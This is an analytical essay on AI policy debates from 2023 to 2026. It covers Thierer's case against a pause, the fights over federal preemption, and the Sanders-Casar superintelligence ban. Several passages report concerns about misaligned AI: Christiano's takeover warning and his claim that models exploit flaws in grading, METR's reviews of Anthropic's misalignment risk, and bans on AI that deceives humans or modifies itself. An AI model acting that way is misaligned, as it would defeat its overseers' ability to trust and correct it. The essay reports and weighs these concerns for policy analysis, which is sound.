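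He also accepts that one or two countries may sometimes have to act alone against a clear and immediate threat. His example is Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plants and that experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It seems to have delayed Iran, but it also infected computers elsewhere, and by early 2023 inspectors had reportedly found traces of near-weapons-grade material at an Iranian site. Thierer expects governments to try similar sabotage against AI programs and fears that it could lead to war. He prefers export controls, if they are narrow and aimed at plainly hostile states. This is somewhat at odds with his doubts about controlling compute, because export controls on chips work only if chips are hard to get elsewhere.

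His main recommendation is constant communication. He recalls the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow and wants governments to consider an equivalent for AI. He also proposes several looser arrangements. Engineers would develop standards through continual adjustment, as they did for the internet. Small coalitions of states, such as the Quad of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, would agree on principles faster than the United Nations can. AI developers would watch for military misuse, warn officials and build a culture of safety among themselves. A semi-official international body might award seals of approval to those who follow good practice.

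These measures are sensible and would take little effort, and most supporters of a pause would want them too. But China and Russia, whose expected defiance is Thierer's main reason for rejecting a pause, don't belong to the Quad or to Digital Nations, his other example of a small coalition. They could join a broader forum, and in February 2023 China and the United States both endorsed a call for responsible military AI along with more than 60 countries. Thierer observes that the call's drafters won this support by avoiding any sweeping commitment. He also suggests the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for the new body, though he has just used its troubles in Iran and Libya to show how little such bodies can control. The agency's inspectors also check binding commitments, which his version would lack.

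### Threat inflation and Russell's prophecy

Thierer insists that "existential" should refer only to threats to humanity's survival. He argues that people who apply the word to social media engage in threat inflation, raising more alarm than a disinterested analysis would support and making the public less sensitive to serious dangers. The restriction is useful, but it is a stronger objection to careless critics of social media than to the people he is answering, who do mean extinction.

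In the "technopanic" paper of May 2024, communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, including Taylor Barkley, director of public policy at the Abundance Institute, ask why such warnings spread. They argue that AI companies gain from describing their products as frighteningly powerful, and that advocacy groups depend on donors who care about extinction, chiefly Open Philanthropy, which had spent nearly half a billion dollars in the field. News outlets cover what draws readers, and an editor at *The Guardian* found that worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times the audience of best-case ones. The paper also cites interviews with early signatories of the pause letter, most of whom were thinking of present-day problems and did not expect an apocalypse.

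Some of this is persuasive as an account of publicity, but it can't show whether the warnings are true, and the same test would discredit companies that profit from playing risks down. The interviews also partly undercut the argument, since they suggest that someone can favor a pause without believing in extinction at all. The authors advise lawmakers to act on actual harms and not hypothetical ones. This is stricter than Thierer's own conditions in Study 291, which would allow action against a probable and irreversible harm before it happens. If a danger could end civilization, lawmakers who waited for actual harm would act too late.

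Both works cite Bertrand Russell as a cautionary example. In 1951 the philosopher predicted that humanity, and perhaps all life on Earth, would die out before the end of the century unless a single government controlled all the major weapons. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. On his blog, Thierer calls Russell "very wrong".

As a flat prediction, Russell's claim was wrong. But survival is weak evidence about how large the danger was, because nobody would have been left to write a policy study if he had been right. Suppose the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war was 1 percent in every year from 1951 to 2000. The chance of avoiding one for all fifty years was about 60 percent, so survival would have been the more likely outcome even at a level of risk that no sane government would choose. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues go further and infer that if the world has managed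 nuclear weapons, it is much more likely to manage a technology that isn't a weapon. They then say that comparing the two risks would be "inaccurate and unhelpful". Russell's example does support Thierer's more modest point that frightened and brilliant people can propose solutions with terrible dangers of their own.

### Thierer's conditions and the evidence of 2026

Whether current AI meets the conditions in Study 291 depends partly on how one reads the "or" in Thierer's list. If one condition is enough, a credible risk of AI systems escaping human control easily qualifies, because such an event would be catastrophic and probably irreversible. If a danger must meet all of them, very little would qualify before it had caused harm. Thierer doesn't say which he means, but his emphasis on concrete harms suggests that he wants at least some evidence that a danger is probable and immediate.

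Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers never intended) was low as of July. METR's best guess, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the claim was right. Thierer could fairly cite this as a reason not to pause AI development.

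METR's reasons for this judgment help Thierer less. It thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had found inadequate support for Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. Safety that depends on models' limited abilities ends when more able models arrive, which a pause is meant to delay.

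The clearest warning of imminent danger came from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. This is one expert's forecast, made without an agreed method. METR's finding for July points to a lower risk at that date, but the two are compatible if AI abilities grow quickly.

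A low probability of catastrophe may also justify some action. In CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, Michael Frank, who shares Thierer's worry about rules that protect incumbents, compares the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids. NASA was spending about $150 million a year to find and track large ones, though nobody thinks an impact is highly probable. The comparison supports monitoring AI more than pausing it, since tracking asteroids doesn't delay anyone's research. It is a good argument for Hadfield's register and for compulsory testing, but a pause would be far more disruptive and needs stronger evidence.

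Christiano's views complicate the case both for and against a pause. In Study 291, Thierer cites him, as head of the Alignment Research Center, for the view that "Don't build powerful AI systems" is a very hard demand to turn into policy, because it needs a kind of international cooperation that usually fails even when the stakes are clear. Yet Christiano also thinks the danger is high, as his warning shows. If he is right about both, governments would need to work out how to verify a pause well before they were sure they wanted one.

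## Testimony to Congress and the fight over federal bills, 2024 to 2026

Thierer took these arguments to Congress repeatedly from 2024 on. At first he mainly wanted lawmakers to restrain the Biden administration. He also asked from the start for a federal law that would override state AI laws (preemption), and by September 2025 that had become his main request.

### Ten principles

On March 21, 2024, Thierer (2024) told a House Oversight subcommittee that President Biden's executive order on AI went beyond the president's legal powers. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests under the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to boost the output of essential goods. Thierer argued that this turned a law for encouraging production into one for restricting it, and he cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general who agreed. He also noted that a later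 president could easily change the order. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Thierer attached ten principles he had written for a new House task force on AI, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Several condense his 2023 work: keep the freedom to innovate as the default, rely on evolving standards, work through existing agencies, and judge AI by its outputs without demanding that every system be explainable. He also wanted a consistent definition of AI and more resources for agencies that need them to fight fraud. In two others, he urged Congress to welcome foreign talent and investment and to weigh AI's importance to national security.

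Thierer wanted Congress to examine how to preempt state rules that would hold back a national market, but he accepted that it could not override them all. He thought preemption would be easier for driverless cars and drones than for insurance, policing or schools.

The remaining principle was to preserve Section 230, and ideally to extend its protection to new AI systems. This is hard to reconcile with his reliance on lawsuits as a backstop. If Section 230 covered what a chatbot writes, a company whose chatbot had urged a child to harm himself could ask a judge to dismiss a lawsuit before trial. The company would then face little liability for a product it had launched without needing approval.

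### A pause on regulation

In an essay that May, which he attached to his June 4 testimony to the Joint Economic Committee, Thierer (2024) wrote that "the pause most needed today is on overzealous regulatory proposals." He proposed what he called a learning-period moratorium, which in this first version would have restrained the federal government as well as the states. For a limited time, there would be no new general AI regulator, no licensing scheme and no "open-ended algorithmic liability", and federal law would override state rules that interfered with a national market.

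Under the moratorium, existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property would still apply to AI. States would keep authority over some of their traditional fields, such as education, insurance and law enforcement. Federal agencies would review how their current rules already covered AI, so that Congress could fill any gaps. Thierer expected the moratorium to give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and to let policymakers test their predictions before acting on them.

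But a review of agency rules can't supply the evidence needed to test predictions. Officials would need test results and incident reports from developers. Thierer's plan allowed transparency measures but didn't require any. It would also have stopped many state experiments with regulation, which are another source of evidence.

Thierer's main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. It barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access or online sales for three years, according to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*. It targeted "multiple and discriminatory taxes", such as a higher rate on a book bought online than on the same book in a shop. Congress made the ban permanent in 2016. He also cited the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which limited federal safety rules for passengers on private spaceflights.

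A state that can't tax internet access can raise the lost revenue elsewhere, but it may have no other way to protect its residents if it can't regulate a dangerous product. The spaceflight law is a closer match because it deals with safety, but it's an awkward precedent for an opponent of licensing. Passengers accept the risk in writing, and the operator still needs a federal launch license, which protects people on the ground. Neither law suggests that a learning period would be short. The tax ban became permanent, and Congress has repeatedly extended the spaceflight moratorium, which now runs until 2028.

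### Brussels, Sacramento and the Senate vote

By 2025 state legislation had become Thierer's main concern. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), his April comments to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, reported more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of the year, compared with 743 in all of 2024. He wrote that Congress would ideally preempt state barriers comprehensively, but he doubted that it could agree on a federal framework and offered the moratorium as an alternative.

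At a minimum, Thierer wanted to stop states from regulating frontier models. His example was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Legislators had introduced similar bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and he predicted that a wave of such laws would be "devastating" to American AI.

In May he testified to a subcommittee of the same committee that American developers were being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect". Companies often find it cheaper to follow a large market's rules everywhere than to make a separate product for that market, so the European Union or California can end up setting standards for people who never elected its lawmakers. Thierer asked the committee to picture an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements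 and liability threats.

The number of bills exaggerates that burden, because most never pass and many are narrow. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, later cited an Alabama law on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and a New Hampshire law on deepfakes of political candidates, neither of which would burden many small developers. The Sacramento Effect is a better argument, particularly for frontier models, because a laboratory trains such a model once, at enormous cost, and can't realistically train another for California.

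The committee had just approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Unlike Thierer's original proposal, the moratorium would have bound only the states. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Much of the opposition was Republican. Lieu later counted 17 Republican governors, 20 Republican attorneys general and 130 Republican state lawmakers against the moratorium. The governors praised the rest of the budget bill but described stripping states of the right to regulate AI as "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned". Senators overwhelmingly rejected the moratorium, but their vote doesn't show that they would reject every federal law that overrides state rules. The moratorium would have lasted ten years and wouldn't have replaced state protections with federal ones.

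### The hearing of September 2025

On September 18, 2025, Thierer (2025) told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress could pass either another moratorium or a law overriding specific kinds of state regulation. If Congress chose the law, he said, it should start by overriding state rules on frontier models, because their effects cross borders and state officials lack technical expertise and classified intelligence. He added that it should also override state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments during development, but that states could still punish discrimination after it happened.

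Thierer wanted NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rather than the states, to oversee the safety of frontier models. CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. He added that Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules, such as transparency requirements or tailored liability.

This was a considerable change from 2023, when he and Neil Chilson had argued for leaving AI to agencies that knew particular industries. He now accepted that one federal body should oversee the most capable models. But he used stronger wording for preemption, saying that Congress "should" preempt the state rules but that it "can" give NIST and CAISI more authority and funding. If Congress did only the first, frontier models could be left with no binding state or federal safety rules of their own.

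His critics focused on that gap. In the House Judiciary Committee transcript *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, calls broad preemption "reckless" and disputes Thierer's history of the internet. States required websites to have privacy policies and companies to report data breaches, though Congress may have left the internet alone. Richards believes these laws created the trust that online business needed. He goes too far when he says that people would otherwise still be afraid to give Amazon their credit card numbers, since Amazon had millions of customers before California passed the first breach-notification law in 2002. Still, the state laws made the internet less "born free" than Thierer suggests.

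Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that Congress hadn't overridden state child-labor laws while it decided whether to pass a national one. He asked whether Congress had ever overridden state laws without replacing them. Richards couldn't think of a case. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is arguably one, since no federal internet tax replaced the state taxes it banned.

However, the safety-law precedents Thierer cites support Raskin. He told the subcommittee that it would be crazy to have 50 FDAs or 50 Federal Aviation Administrations. That's true, but in those fields the single national standard came with a requirement for approval before sale, which he rejects for AI.

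Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, warned that a federal law could accidentally bar lawsuits like Megan Garcia's. Garcia, who was in the room, was suing Character Technologies and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after exchanges with a chatbot. Such suits rely partly on common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case on matters like negligence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that a statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked common-law claims over a device the FDA had approved. Thierer's written testimony quotes that statute as a precedent for preemption.

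Thierer answered that state laws on civil rights, fraud, unfair practices and consumer protection would all remain in force, and that America had plenty of trial lawyers. "We should throw the book at bad actors," he said. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman, also wanted to protect common-law claims, and Congress could do so with a clear sentence in the bill. That would answer Johnson's objection, but it wouldn't address the problem of a dangerous model that hasn't yet injured anyone.

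The two sides were closer than the hearing's title suggested. Lieu asked Richards how a company could cope if 17 states each required different tests of the same model. Richards conceded that it would be very challenging and said he would welcome a reasonable federal law that overrode state laws. When Lieu told Thierer that Congress wasn't going to "preempt with nothing", Thierer proposed borrowing ideas from California and New York for a federal bill. Issa agreed that preemption without a solution would not be well received.

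The two sides still disagreed about whether to override state laws before passing a federal one, and the critics had the better argument. Ross said some AI companies wanted preemption because they knew they could then keep Congress from acting. Whatever their motives, the companies would have less reason to accept a federal law once state laws were gone. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who had opposed SB 1047, doubted that NIST could do the job after the Trump administration's cuts. A law that gave CAISI its powers and overrode state laws at the same time would answer both concerns.

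### Public ownership and the superintelligence ban

In June 2026 Thierer and his R Street colleague Nicholas Thielman attacked a proposal far more drastic than licensing, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026). By their account, the bill would put a 50 percent tax on companies that run data centers, AI services or advanced robotics and have at least $200 million in annual gross receipts. The money would go into a $7 trillion fund that would pay every citizen at least $1,000. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI work.

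Thierer and Thielman object that the tax would fall on receipts and that the leading laboratories had no profits to share. A company that took in $10 billion and spent $12 billion would owe $5 billion, and its loss would grow from $2 billion to $7 billion. This objection is strong against the tax they describe but weaker against a public shareholding, which Sanders has also proposed, because a transfer of shares takes no cash from the company. Their other worry, that politicians would gain control over computing, applies to both the tax and the shareholding. They note that Trump and Sam Altman have also shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI.

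On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill would ban the development and deployment of such systems. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, had rules and a review process in place.

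According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), after the pause developers would submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. People who broke or evaded the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The government would also seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed it.

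Five days later Thierer and Thielman replied in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026). They object to the prison terms, the open-ended pause and the power of the new department, which they think would threaten free speech as well as innovation. They also stress the economic cost and cite a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. That figure indicates how much a long pause could disrupt, but not whether the investment is safe, and a sponsor of the bill could take its size as a reason to pass the bill quickly.

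The bill's definitions are easier to criticize. AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Read literally, the ban on deception could cover a program that bluffs at poker, and the best models of 2026 arguably already match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people who want much stricter regulation than Thierer does also rejected the plan. Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, thought a temporary pause might be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposed a permanent ban by one country alone.

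Thierer and Thielman also accuse Sanders of an "apparent contradiction". In the summer he wanted to fund public programs from the income of AI companies, and in September he wanted to restrict the development that produces that income. They argue that tighter restrictions would leave less income to collect.

This is right as economics, but it describes a trade-off, and the two policies are still logically compatible. Governments tax cigarettes while trying to reduce smoking. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI systems. If companies could keep selling their existing models, they would still earn revenue. They might even lose less money for a while, since Thierer and Thielman themselves reported in June that the laboratories' research spending was growing faster than their revenue.

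The charge is stronger when applied to the size of the fund. A $7 trillion fund requires a huge and prosperous industry, and investors value AI companies largely for the growth that a pause would interrupt. Sanders probably couldn't have both a long pause and the full $7 trillion. The two bills would conflict much more directly if the ban on precursor traits took current models off the market, because there would be little revenue left to share.

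Thierer and Thielman suggest, based on the supposed contradiction, that the bills' true purpose may be government control for its own sake. That doesn't follow, because someone can believe both that the public should share in the profits of AI and that its most dangerous forms should not exist.

### The law in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted the Sanders-Casar bill or any of the three other major frontier AI proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news outlet Transformer, compares the other three. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

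The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three proposals to the licensing that Thierer has opposed since 2023. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

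Binding rules specifically for frontier developers have so far come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

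It is too early to test Thierer's prediction that such laws would be devastating. Investment has boomed during the first year of California's SB 53, but that law is much milder than the bill he was warning about, and the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. New York's law is unlikely to affect his entrepreneur in a garage, because it has a revenue threshold. The reporting deadlines don't conflict either, since a company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. In practice, the strictest state sets the standard for the country, which is the strongest part of Thierer's complaint about Sacramento. None of the three federal proposals would change this, because all would leave stronger state laws in place.
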